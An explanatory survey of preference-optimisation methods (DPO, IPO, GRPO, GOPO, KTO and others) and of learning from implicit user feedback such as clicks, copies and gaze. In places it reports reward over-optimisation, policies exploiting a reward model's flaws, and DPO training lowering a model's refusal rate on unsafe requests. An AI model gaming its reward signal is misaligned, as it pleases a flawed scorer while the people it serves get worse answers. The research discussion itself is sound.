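A model trained with offline DPO can get worse with further training, even though there is no separate reward model to exploit and no new samples to search through. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO, SLiC and IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with the squared error $(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - 1)^2$. They tested each loss with seven values of $\beta$ and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

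Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. With a small $\beta$, which allows more movement, most runs peaked after training on a quarter of the data. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was the least affected, probably because its loss rises again once the gap between implicit rewards passes 1.

A formula from earlier work on reward models fits the rise and fall:

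$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL divergence from the reference model}}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the setup. For example, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, quality peaks at $d \approx 2.7$ (a KL divergence of 7.4) and falls back to its starting level at a KL divergence of about 55.

The training loss does not show when quality peaks. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between a DPO or SLiC model's win rate and either its loss or how accurately its implicit rewards ordered pairs. Yuan and colleagues had found that RRHF's loss tracked quality, but they measured quality with the reward model used in training, which is a much easier test. A developer using DPO therefore needs an outside judge to decide when to stop training.

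Later remedies have had mixed success. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found that with $\beta = 0.01$, all but one of the earlier methods it tested still over-optimised, including those with extra regularisation. Its own method, which corrects for the difference between the stored responses and those the current policy would write, did not over-optimise.

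### When preferred responses become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on how much training changes the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 40%, the other response 40%, and all remaining responses 20%. Training lowers the preferred response to 20% and the other to 5%. The preferred response is now four times as likely as the other, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63. But the total probability of the remaining responses, which nobody has judged, has risen to 75%.

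Contradictory labels make this worse. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, in which one comparison favors $y_1$ over $y_2$ and another favors the reverse. The loss is lowest when the policy treats the two equally. It can do this by giving each 50%, or by giving both almost nothing and putting nearly all the probability on $y_3$, which is not in the data. So even though a fixed dataset controls which responses the scorer judges, the policy can still shift probability to responses outside it. Longer rankings don't remove the problem, because Plackett–Luce also uses only the gaps between scores. Lowering every score in the list by the same amount leaves its loss unchanged.

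Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the preferred response's probability *likelihood displacement*. They showed it by training models with DPO on a single prompt with two one-token responses. The table gives the preferred token's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Training pair | Before | Lowest | Opposite tokens that gained |
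|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 | 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 | 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 | 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

They explain this geometrically. A language model represents each token as a vector and the context as another, and a token's score is the inner product of the two. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the context vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". In a simplified example, the vectors are single numbers that measure negativity: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 1.5 for "Never". "No" minus "Never" is −0.5, and moving the context by that amount changes the scores by +0.5 for "Yes", −0.5 for "No" and −0.75 for "Never". The score for "No" falls less than the score for "Never", as intended, but the score for "Yes" rises.

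Displacement is therefore worst when the two responses are similar, and it can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. A pair of refusals with slightly different wording is the kind that would cause this. Removing the pairs whose responses had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop. This worked better than adding a fine-tuning loss on the preferred response, though their analysis shows that such a loss also helps. RRHF's imitation term is a loss of this kind, so it gives some protection, although it also limits how far RRHF can improve a model.

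Some displacement is normal. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO, so those responses start out unusually likely, and almost any change to the policy will lower their probability. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, win rates at first improved as the probability of preferred responses fell, and declined only later. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also observed this drop in probability on test prompts. Researchers are still modifying the loss to prevent it, as in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026).

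### Growth in length

Over-optimisation is easiest to measure in response length. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two datasets in which people had only a slight preference for longer responses. Preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average, well beyond the typical length of either preferred or rejected responses. A smaller $\beta$ made them even longer.

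Their remedy subtracts a cost $\alpha$ per token from the reward that DPO is derived from. The loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

Ordinary DPO initially gives every pair's gradient a weight of 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the weight falls to 0.38 if the preferred response is 50 tokens longer than the other, and rises to 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter. The policy thus learns more from pairs where people preferred the shorter response.

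When Park and colleagues compared models that wrote answers of similar length, the length penalty raised win rates by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. GPT-4 judged the answers, and because it is known to favour long ones, a gain at equal length is more convincing. The penalty doesn't prevent over-optimisation in general, though. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests, win rates still rose and then fell when the penalty was applied, so length was only one of the features that the policy exaggerated.

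### Training on wrong rankings

Rankings can be wrong even if the policy never games them. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, modify the Plackett–Luce loss to allow for this. They assume that the recorded ranking could be wrong with probability $\rho$, and prepare for the order that would cost the policy most:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\text{recorded order}) + \rho\,\max_{\text{orders}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}$$

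The order with the highest loss always runs from the policy's lowest score to its highest, so sorting the scores finds it without checking all 40,320 possible orders of eight responses. In the running example from the section on listwise losses, A, B and C have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1. The recorded order A, B, C has a loss of 1.57, and the highest-loss order, C, A, B, has a loss of 2.28. With $\rho = 0.05$, the robust loss is $0.95 \times 1.57 + 0.05 \times 2.28 = 1.60$.

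The added term grows as the policy's scores spread apart, so it penalises overconfidence. With two responses and $\rho = 0.05$, the loss is lowest when the scores give the recorded order a probability of 95%. The ordinary loss keeps falling as that probability approaches 100%, even if the recorded order is wrong.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, by corrupting the training rankings in two ways. A near-tie error swaps the two neighbours with the closest ratings, and a top-rank error moves a lower-ranked response into first place. The table shows how well Qwen3-8B reproduced clean test rankings, measured by Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

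| Training rankings | DPO | Plackett–Luce | Robust, $\rho = 0.05$ | Robust, $\rho = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near-tie errors in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Top-rank errors in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Top-rank errors in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

Near-tie errors did little harm even when they affected every ranking. Top-rank errors did much more harm, since the first choice in Plackett–Luce compares the supposed winner with the whole list. When every first place was wrong, Plackett–Luce kept slightly more of its accuracy than DPO, probably because the rest of a longer ranking still contains correct comparisons. With errors in 40% of the rankings, DPO lost less accuracy than Plackett–Luce but still scored lower.

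The robust loss tolerates wrong labels better, but it adds another sensitive setting, $\rho$. Across two model sizes and four kinds of corruption, $\rho = 0.05$ beat plain Plackett–Luce every time, but $\rho = 0.10$ did worse in seven of the eight cases. The gains at $\rho = 0.05$ were small except when every first place was wrong.

In a second experiment, the policy wrote new candidates during training and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with the dataset's preferred ones. With the ordinary loss, moving from two candidates to four lowered Qwen3-8B's win rate from 25.0% to 23.8%. With the robust term ($\rho = 0.05$), the same change raised it from 27.7% to 28.9%. Most of the total improvement, from 25.0% to 28.9%, came from the robust term.

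### GRPO and its group advantage

RRHF's original selling point was that it avoided PPO's critic, but GRPO has no critic either. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and DeepSeek later used it for its large general model V3, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, with rewards from a reward model or a program, the advantage of response $i$ is

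$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in the response gets this advantage, and the update uses PPO's clipping and a KL penalty. The group's average replaces the critic's prediction.

With a learned reward model, GRPO keeps the policy, the reference model and the reward model in memory. RRHF needs the same three models once it samples online with a KL penalty, so it uses less memory than GRPO only in offline training. GRPO replaces PPO's critic with extra samples. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that DeepSeekMath used 64 responses per question. GRPO still needs tuning. In the 2025 paper's own tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training fluctuated sharply with groups of two and was steadier with four or eight.

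GRPO compares responses, but it isn't a ranking loss. If the labels of A, B and C in the earlier example (0.9, 0.5 and 0.1) are used as rewards, the advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. GRPO therefore raises the probability of A, lowers that of C and doesn't directly change that of B. RRHF would raise A and lower B, because the policy wrongly scores B above A. A ranking loss corrects mistakes in the policy's own ordering, and its effect weakens or stops once the order is right. GRPO's advantages depend only on the rewards, so it would keep raising A even if A were already the most likely response.

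The difference is smaller in simple cases. In a group of two with unequal rewards, the advantages are always +1 and −1, so only the order matters. *Humanline* (2025) uses such groups to run GRPO offline on stored preference pairs. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that when rewards are 0 or 1, GRPO without clipping and DPO both use pairs of responses to raise the probability of the correct one and lower that of the incorrect one, and differ only in how they weight each pair. In DPO, the weight depends on the policy's current implicit rewards.

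In GRPO, if $k$ of $G$ responses to a question are correct, the size of the update is proportional to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows. This factor is 0.5 when four of eight responses are correct, 0.33 when one is, and zero when all or none are. If the policy answers a question correctly 90% of the time, 43% of its groups of eight will contain only correct responses and so produce no update.

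GRPO still depends on its scorer. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, points out that if the reward model ranks two responses in the wrong order, the update pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Because GRPO samples online, it also searches for replies that the reward model overrates, as online RRHF did.

### Rank-based advantages

If a reward model learned only from comparisons, the order of its scores may be more reliable than their size. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces GRPO's advantages with evenly spaced values based on rank, from +2 for the best response to −2 for the worst. For example, if three responses have rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, GRPO gives them advantages of 1.40, −0.56 and −0.84, while GOPO gives them 2, 0 and −2.

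The GOPO experiments used Qwen3 models and groups of eight responses, with GPT-5 as judge. At a medium sampling temperature, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with GOPO won 52% to 59% of comparisons on Reddit summaries and 46% to 56% on chat against the GRPO model at matching points in training. It also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. But GOPO's advantage values are larger, with an average square of 1.71 for groups of eight, compared with 1 for GRPO, and its policy moved away from the reference model faster. Some of the extra speed may therefore come from larger updates.

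Using ranks limits the influence of a single outlier score, but it doesn't stop gaming, since a reply that exploits the reward model's flaws to rank first is still reinforced the most. It also doesn't help with near-ties. Both methods turn tiny differences in reward into full-sized advantages, whereas LiPO-λ gives such differences little weight.

### Follow the Winners

de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, derive both DPO and GRPO from a single framework. They treat training as making a policy more likely to produce responses that win comparisons. If the comparison is a Plackett–Luce ranking of two responses, the result is DPO. If it picks one winner from a group, with odds that grow exponentially with reward, the update compares each reward with $\log \sum_k e^{r_k}$. Replacing that quantity with the group's average reward gives GRPO's advantage, before the division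 by the standard deviation. The link to GRPO is looser than the link to DPO, because the replacement turns the objective into an upper bound, and raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee raising the objective itself.

The derivation also shows that when rewards are noisy, ranking pulls good and bad responses towards the middle. This is because a pairwise comparison depends on how often a response wins, whereas GRPO depends on its average reward. Suppose rewards average 0 overall with a standard deviation of 1. If a response's reward varies with a standard deviation of 1.7, an average reward of 1 counts as only 0.5, and an average of −1 counts as −0.5.

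Small experiments confirmed this. The learner had to choose between an option worth 10 on average and a very noisy one worth 0. As the noise grew, DPO ended up choosing at random, while GRPO kept finding the better option as long as its learning rate was reduced to match. But when rewards occasionally took extreme values, GRPO became unstable and the rank-based methods did not.

The paper's own algorithm, FTW, is meant for agents that act in software systems. GRPO has to start every response in a group from the same situation, which is often impractical on a live service. FTW instead stores past attempts, repeatedly draws $C$ of them at random, and trains the policy to imitate the best $K$, with a KL penalty. This is close to RRHF's fine-tuning term without its ranking loss. The best available response limits how much the policy can improve, but that limit can rise during training because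 the store keeps gaining the policy's newer attempts.

On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, FTW with $C = 5$ and $K = 1$ or 2 learned about as well as GRPO and PPO. With $K = 3$ it collapsed after solving about 40% of puzzles. When fewer than three of the five attempts succeeded, the best three included failures, which the policy then imitated. This happens in 68% of draws if 40% of stored attempts are successes, and in 94% if 20% are, so as the success rate falls, the policy imitates failures more often and gets worse still. With $K = 1$, the policy imitates a failure only if all five attempts failed, which happens in 8% of draws at a 40% success rate.

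FTW also scored 35.5% on a test of more than 50,000 questions that a model answers with a search tool, compared with 33.6% for GRPO and 32.5% for PPO. de Vries and colleagues took the GRPO and PPO figures from an earlier paper instead of rerunning those methods, and they describe FTW as matching the two methods rather than beating them.

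## What do clicks, reactions and other behaviour reveal about a response?

Every ranking described so far came from a person, a model or a program whose task was to judge responses. Users come for something else, such as a working spreadsheet formula or some company for the evening, and the product records what they do along the way. This behaviour reflects the quality of a response only if the user read the response, formed an opinion of it and had a reason to act on that opinion. Many users who like a response do nothing, and many act for reasons unrelated to its quality.

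### What each signal may mean

Users may continue a conversation whether or not the last response helped them. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's developers treated a further message within ten minutes as a sign of an engaging and satisfactory response, but a user who writes "that didn't work either" after two minutes would also meet that criterion.

The table lists the main signals. The rate for thumbs comes from a live chatbot at Amazon, described in *From Metrics to Meaning* (Zhao, Patterson and colleagues). The entry on copying follows *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which presents it as an observation, not a measurement. Entries without a number describe when a product can record the signal.

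| Signal | What it may mean | How common | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The response was helpful or poor | 3–4% of questions at Amazon | Politeness at the end of a chat, or annoyance at an earlier response |
| Heart | The user liked the response a lot | About 0.1% of messages at Meta | A warm subject or a goodbye |
| Regeneration | The response was unsatisfactory | Only where the product has a button for it | Curiosity about alternatives |
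| Copying | The response is worth using | Common for factual questions, rare in casual chat | Pasting an error elsewhere to ask about it |
| Editing | The response was close, and the changes mark its faults | Only where users work on the text inside the product | A change of plan, or details the model could not know |
| Accepting code | The suggestion fits | Available for every suggestion in a code editor | Accepting it to rewrite later, or missing a bug |
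| Continuing | Interest | Available for every response | An unsolved problem |
| Returning another day | The product is useful | Available for every user, but not tied to one response | Habit, or an employer's choice of software |
| Mouse movement | Attention to a passage | Available on most computers, not on phones | Scrolling, or a mouse left lying still |
| Gaze | Attention to a passage | Only with a camera and the user's consent | Confusing text that takes longer to read |

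Unlike most user behaviour, editing produces a comparison between two responses to the same prompt, and the user evidently preferred the edited version to the original. Regeneration also leaves two responses to compare, but a user who stops after the second may have been satisfied or may have given up.

### The few who react

Over two months, users of the Amazon chatbot asked 8,029 questions and rated 270 of the answers, only 41 of them positively. We can't tell from these ratings alone what share of users were satisfied, because satisfied and dissatisfied users may leave ratings at different rates. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 1% of them press thumbs-up, while 8% of the 400 dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. The log then contains 6 positive and 32 negative ratings, so 84% are negative even though most users are satisfied. If both groups left ratings at the same rate, the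 same log would mean that only 16% were satisfied.

This *selection bias* can reverse a conclusion. Amazon updated the chatbot between the two months, and a regression on a sample of rated answers suggested that the update had raised ratings by 0.164. Zhao and colleagues then estimated the effect again, using a larger sample that included unrated answers. Automated metrics scored each answer on six properties, such as whether it kept to its sources and covered the whole question. A statistical model fitted to past ratings used these scores to predict how users would have rated each answer. By this estimate, the update had lowered ratings by 0.059.

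Both numbers are uncertain. The first is based on only 134 rated answers, and the share of positive ratings in the full log had fallen from 17% to 15%. The second depends on the assumption that the six properties affect the opinions of raters and non-raters in the same way, which selection bias puts in doubt. It also depends on a learned scorer, and nobody had an independent measure of satisfaction to check it against.

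According to *CharacterFlywheel*, users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question that had made it possible. Classifiers trained to predict these reactions therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions. They also relied too much on how happy the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between romantic role-play and image requests, so a classifier could predict reactions well by recognising the type of conversation without assessing the response.

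### Clicks depend on what people saw

Search engines faced a related problem long before chatbots. People look at the top results more than the lower ones, so the first result gets clicks that a better result further down misses, an effect called *position bias*. An engine that counts every click in a result's favour therefore tends to confirm its own order. Another method is to treat a clicked result as better than the higher-ranked results the user skipped. This can only produce evidence against the existing order, and rankers trained this way tend to reverse it.

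Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, start from a simple model of clicking:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{examined} \mid \text{position}) \times P(\text{click} \mid \text{examined})$$

Only the second factor depends on the quality of the result. The first, the *propensity*, is the chance that the user's opinion can show up in the data. Dividing by the propensity removes the effect of position.

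Suppose 1,000 people see a page with two results. Each person has a 90% chance of looking at the first result, which gets 90 clicks, and a 30% chance of looking at the second, which gets 45. Dividing each result's clicks by its chance of being seen gives $90/0.9 = 100$ and $45/0.3 = 150$, the number of clicks each would get if everyone looked at both. The second result is better, even though it received half as many clicks.

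The engine still needs the propensities, and it can estimate them by moving results around. If 8% of users click a result when it is in first place and 2% click it when it is in fifth, users examine fifth place a quarter as often as first. Only these ratios matter, because multiplying every propensity by the same number doesn't change which result ranks higher. Joachims and colleagues ran such an experiment for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles, swapping the top result with one from a random place among the first 21. The lowest propensity was about 0.12 times that of first place.

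A click at that position counts more than eight times as much as a click at the top, so a few accidental clicks can distort the result. In simulations with little data, the correction made the results worse. *Clipping* limits this problem by setting a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 0.25, no click has a weight above four. Clipping reduces noise but brings back some of the bias.

As the number of simulated clicks grew, the corrected ranker approached the performance of one trained on complete relevance judgements. The uncorrected ranker hardly improved, because more clicks don't remove a bias that affects all of them.

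The simple model leaves out some influences, such as users' tendency to trust whatever the engine puts first. Position also affects how people read two chatbot answers shown side by side. Chang and colleagues found that people read the left answer faster than the right one and concentrated on different parts of each.

### Why a single answer needs a different correction

Nearly everyone who asks an ordinary chatbot a question looks at its one answer, so dividing by the chance of examination changes almost nothing. What varies is the chance that a satisfied user does anything about it. Wang, Yang and colleagues write a copy as the product of two yes-or-no quantities:

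$$\text{copied} = \text{liked} \times \text{acted}$$

A copy requires both. The absence of a copy may mean that the user disliked the response, or that the user liked it and had no reason to copy it. The balance between these explanations depends on the conversation, as in this invented example:

| | Factual question | Casual chat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the user likes the response | 60% | 60% |
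| Chance that a user who likes it copies it | 50% | 5% |
| Copies per 100 responses | 30 | 3 |
| Chance that the user liked it, given no copy | 43% | 59% |

Users like factual answers and casual chat responses equally often, but a reward model trained on raw copying data would rate the factual answers ten times higher. When a user doesn't copy a casual chat response, the probability that they liked it falls only from 60% to 59%.

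If a developer knew the chance of acting (the propensity), dividing by it would give the right average in both columns. A search engine can run a swap experiment, showing the same result in two places to change the propensity without changing the quality. Chat has no simple equivalent, because the chance of copying depends on the question and the answer. The log contains only the product of the share of users who like the response and the share of those who copy it, so thirty copies per hundred could also mean that half of users like the response and 60% of those copy it.

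The paper's method, ImplicitRM, trains two small networks on top of an existing language model. One estimates whether the user liked the response, and the other estimates whether the user was inclined to act. For each response that nobody copied, the method uses both estimates to judge how likely each explanation is, such as that the user disliked the response or liked it but wasn't inclined to act. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting reward model is unbiased if these likelihoods are correct, but data on copying can't guarantee that they are. The formula treats the two factors alike, so the model would fit the data equally well if the two networks exchanged roles.

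On HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses, ImplicitRM explained 31% of the variation in whether people had rated a response as good. A model that counted every uncopied response as disliked explained 12%. Plain propensity weighting explained only 6%, because it still counted uncopied responses as disliked. The corresponding method in search needs only the clicked results because it compares each one with the other results on the page, but a chat has no other results to compare.

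These copies were simulated from the ratings using the paper's own formula, so the experiment shows how well ImplicitRM recovers preferences when the formula holds, not whether it holds for real users. The simulations suggest that correction matters more when fewer liked responses are copied. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM explained about 65 percentage points more of the variation than the uncorrected model when one in ten liked responses led to a copy, and about 10 points more when nine in ten did.

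### Mouse movement and gaze

People also leave traces while they read, such as gaze and mouse movements, before they decide whether to react. Chang and colleagues tested how informative these traces are. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to choose a topic they didn't know well and question one or two chatbots about it. A website used the workers' webcams to estimate where they were looking, and logged gaze and mouse position about ten times a second. The workers then rated the responses. The dataset covers 59 workers and 1,336 questions.

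The main test was to predict which of two answers a worker preferred, in 695 side-by-side comparisons. Reward models that used only the text were right about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 64% using features such as the time spent on each answer and the furthest point the worker had read to. Workers tended to prefer the answer they had spent longer on and read further into.

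The 64% is probably too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons on which they then tested the classifier. With all the features, accuracy was 60.7%. Some features also covered the time when workers were entering their ratings, so part of the mouse signal may come from the act of rating, information that a live product would not have.

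Mouse movement was more informative than gaze. The classifier's accuracy fell from 64% to 62.7% without gaze data and to 60.9% without mouse data. Long answers force people to scroll, so the cursor follows their eyes. With short answers the cursor can be anywhere, and the classifier relied more on gaze.

The classifier then served as the scorer for DPO on eight small language models, whose answers GPT-4.1 mini graded from 1 to 10. DPO raised the average grade by 0.35 points over fine-tuning alone when the scorer used mouse features but not gaze, and by 0.12 when it read only the text. The scorer with both mouse and gaze features predicted the workers' choices best, but the gain was only 0.19, so a small improvement in predicting preferences doesn't guarantee a better policy.

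Unlike an ordinary reward model, this kind of scorer can't score a response until somebody has read it, so each new round of training needs new readers. It also requires companies to track how people read, and Chang and colleagues warn that some might do so without consent.

### Estimating satisfaction from the conversation

Most conversations contain no reaction, but in many the user's own words hint at how satisfied they were. *Satisfaction estimation* uses a model to predict this from the conversation. A well-known method is SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics), which Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*.

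In SPUR, a language model first reads conversations that users marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and explains what in the user's messages showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It then condenses these explanations into ten criteria for satisfaction and ten for dissatisfaction. Finally, it scores new conversations against both lists. Typical signs of satisfaction include direct praise, while dissatisfied users complain or change the subject. The criteria are in plain language, so a developer can see why a conversation scored badly.

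Microsoft tested SPUR on conversations with its Copilot chatbot, treating users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the correct answers. It measured performance with a weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of cases of each kind that a method finds with how often its labels are right.

| Method | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| SPUR with GPT-4 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4 without the criteria | 74.1 |
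| Best method based on text embeddings | 57.0 |
| Open-source reward model | 17.8 |

The criteria raised GPT-4's unaided score by only 3.3 points. The reward model's score is low, since random guessing between two labels would score about 50. Its cut-off between satisfied and dissatisfied may have been badly placed, so the result doesn't prove that reward scores contain no information about satisfaction.

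SPUR also inherits the selection bias of its labels. *RUBICON* (2024) explains that SPUR's criteria come from conversations users had voted on, and the Copilot test used such conversations too. Users who vote may also be more likely to write "perfect, thanks" than those who leave without voting. The method could therefore be less accurate for the majority who don't vote, the group it is supposed to cover.

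SPUR performed less well when *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) tested it on three other sets of dialogues and added a neutral category, which SPUR was not designed for. Most of SPUR's scores were between 32 and 50 out of 100. Test sets can also hide failures. According to *CAUSE*, those for task-oriented systems, such as booking assistants, consist largely of dialogues with satisfied users, so they contain few examples of the dissatisfaction that developers most need to detect.

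The accuracy of a language model's estimate of satisfaction depends heavily on how the developer asks for it. In *LLM-Rubric* (2025), a model that rated overall satisfaction directly did worse than always guessing the average rating. The paper's method first asks the model eight narrower questions, then learns how each human judge's overall rating depends on the answers. Its error was roughly half that of always guessing the average.

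Learning about each judge helps, which suggests that satisfaction depends on the person as well as the response. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, using 6,474 responses that 90 people had rated from 1 to 5 while planning trips, recipes, gifts and courses of study. Ratings from general-purpose language-model judges correlated only weakly with the users' ratings, at 0.13 to 0.21. The correlation for a judge modelled on SPUR was 0.13, but this judge was at a disadvantage because it could give only two different ratings.

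Giving a judge a summary of the user's earlier ratings on other kinds of task raised the correlation to 0.36. But reusing the user's rating of a similar past response, without judging the new one, gave a correlation of 0.33, so much of the improvement seems to come from knowing how generously the user rates. The judge with the summary was noticeably better at finding responses that users disliked, which is more useful for deciding what to fix.

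Satisfaction is also different from engagement. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) measures satisfaction with SPUR, on a scale from −100 to 100, and uses the number of words a user types as a separate proxy for engagement. Separating them makes sense because a user whose problem is still unsolved may type a lot.

### What a satisfied user may not know

Even a perfect estimate of satisfaction wouldn't measure what the user can't judge. People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and a confident wrong answer can please them as much as a correct one. In *LLM-Rubric*, the percentage of factually correct sentences had a correlation of about 0.2 with overall satisfaction, no better than the language model's direct rating. The same limitation applies to the mouse-and-gaze study, whose workers deliberately chose unfamiliar topics. Their reading behaviour may predict which answer they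 preferred without showing which was more accurate.

A user may also be pleased with a response that harms someone else. Liu and colleagues found chat logs in which users praised models for fulfilling requests the models should have refused.

Most of the signals in the table arrive within seconds or minutes of the response, too early to reflect some of its effects. A user who asks whether a home office is tax-deductible might give a thumbs-up to a wrong "yes" and complain about a correct "no", but the tax authority may not object until the following year. Code that a programmer accepts today may fail under heavy use in six months, and a student who copies a good essay may be satisfied and learn nothing. Return visits on later days cover a longer period, but by then the user has seen many responses, and developers can't tell which of them brought the user back.

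## How can a model learn from a thumbs-up or a click without a comparison?

DPO and the ranking losses compare responses, but a thumbs-up on a single response comes with no other response to compare it to. Dropping the term for the missing response from the DPO loss doesn't work well, because training could then lower the loss just by making every liked response more likely.

Methods for single responses therefore need another baseline. A signal classifier compares a response with responses to other prompts. KTO compares the response with how far the policy has moved on average. When a user sees several items at once and clicks some of them, Mult-DPO compares the clicked items with the rest.

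### Predicting the signal

A signal classifier is a language model with a single output $u(x,y)$, which a sigmoid turns into a probability $p = \sigma(u)$ that the user will react. The training loss, which *CharacterFlywheel* gives for most of its signals, is the binary cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{signal}} = -\big[\, s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p) \,\big]$$

where $s$ is 1 if the signal occurred and 0 if it didn't. If the classifier predicts a 10% chance of a heart, the loss is 2.30 when the user leaves one and 0.11 when the user doesn't. The prediction then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning.

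Rare signals make this hard to train. With one heart per thousand messages, a classifier that always answers 0.1% already has an average loss of only 0.008. Han and colleagues therefore raised the share of hearts in their training data to 10%. That is equivalent to keeping every heart and about one in 111 of the unmarked messages, so it multiplies the odds of a heart by 111 and inflates the predictions:

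| True chance of a heart | Prediction after upsampling |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.2% | 18% |
| 1% | 53% |
| 10% | 93% |

Subtracting $\ln 111 \approx 4.71$ from $u$ recovers the true probabilities. Without that correction, the scores overstate how often users react with a heart. Meta's baseline model averaged 0.022 on a fixed set of prompts, about 22 times the live rate.

The inflation preserves the order of responses, so it does no harm when training only picks the best of several responses to a prompt, as Meta's training did with four. But it can distort average scores. Suppose every response from one model has a 0.19% chance of a heart, while a tenth of another model's responses have a 1% chance and the rest have a 0.1% chance. Both models would receive hearts at the same rate, but their average uncorrected scores would be 17% and 14%.

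On later conversations, Meta's classifier scored a random hearted response above a random unmarked one 85% of the time. Those two responses usually answer different prompts, so differences in topic may explain some of that accuracy.

Han and colleagues also tested whether a classifier trained on single responses can compare two responses to the same prompt. They took Anthropic's helpfulness data, kept one random response from each pair, and labeled it 1 if people had preferred it and 0 if they hadn't. The resulting classifier was about 3% less accurate at ordering pairs than an ordinary pairwise reward model, and the gap became marginal above 100,000 examples. This is encouraging, but the test left out the main difficulty, which is that hearts are much more common for some subjects than others. Because the response was chosen at random, every prompt was equally likely to get a 1 or a 0, so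 the subject didn't help the classifier predict the label.

Meta's classifier also gave low scores to justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward. The classifier was also poor at telling factual responses from false ones. *CharacterFlywheel* did not use such classifiers directly in reinforcement learning. It only used their predictions of continued conversation and thumbs-up as extra scores when selecting sampled responses for fine-tuning.

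### KTO's value function

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) trains the policy directly on responses marked good or bad, without a scorer. It is named after the psychologists who developed *prospect theory*, an account of how people value uncertain outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, each further dollar matters less to them, and losses weigh more than equal gains. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied prospect theory to language models in *KTO*.

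Let $\ell = \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which is DPO's implicit reward before multiplication by $\beta$. The value of a response is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(\ell - z_0)\big) & \text{if marked good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \ell)\big) & \text{if marked bad} \end{cases}$$

and the loss is $\lambda_D - v$ for a good response and $\lambda_U - v$ for a bad one. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ (for "desirable" and "undesirable") are both 1 by default.

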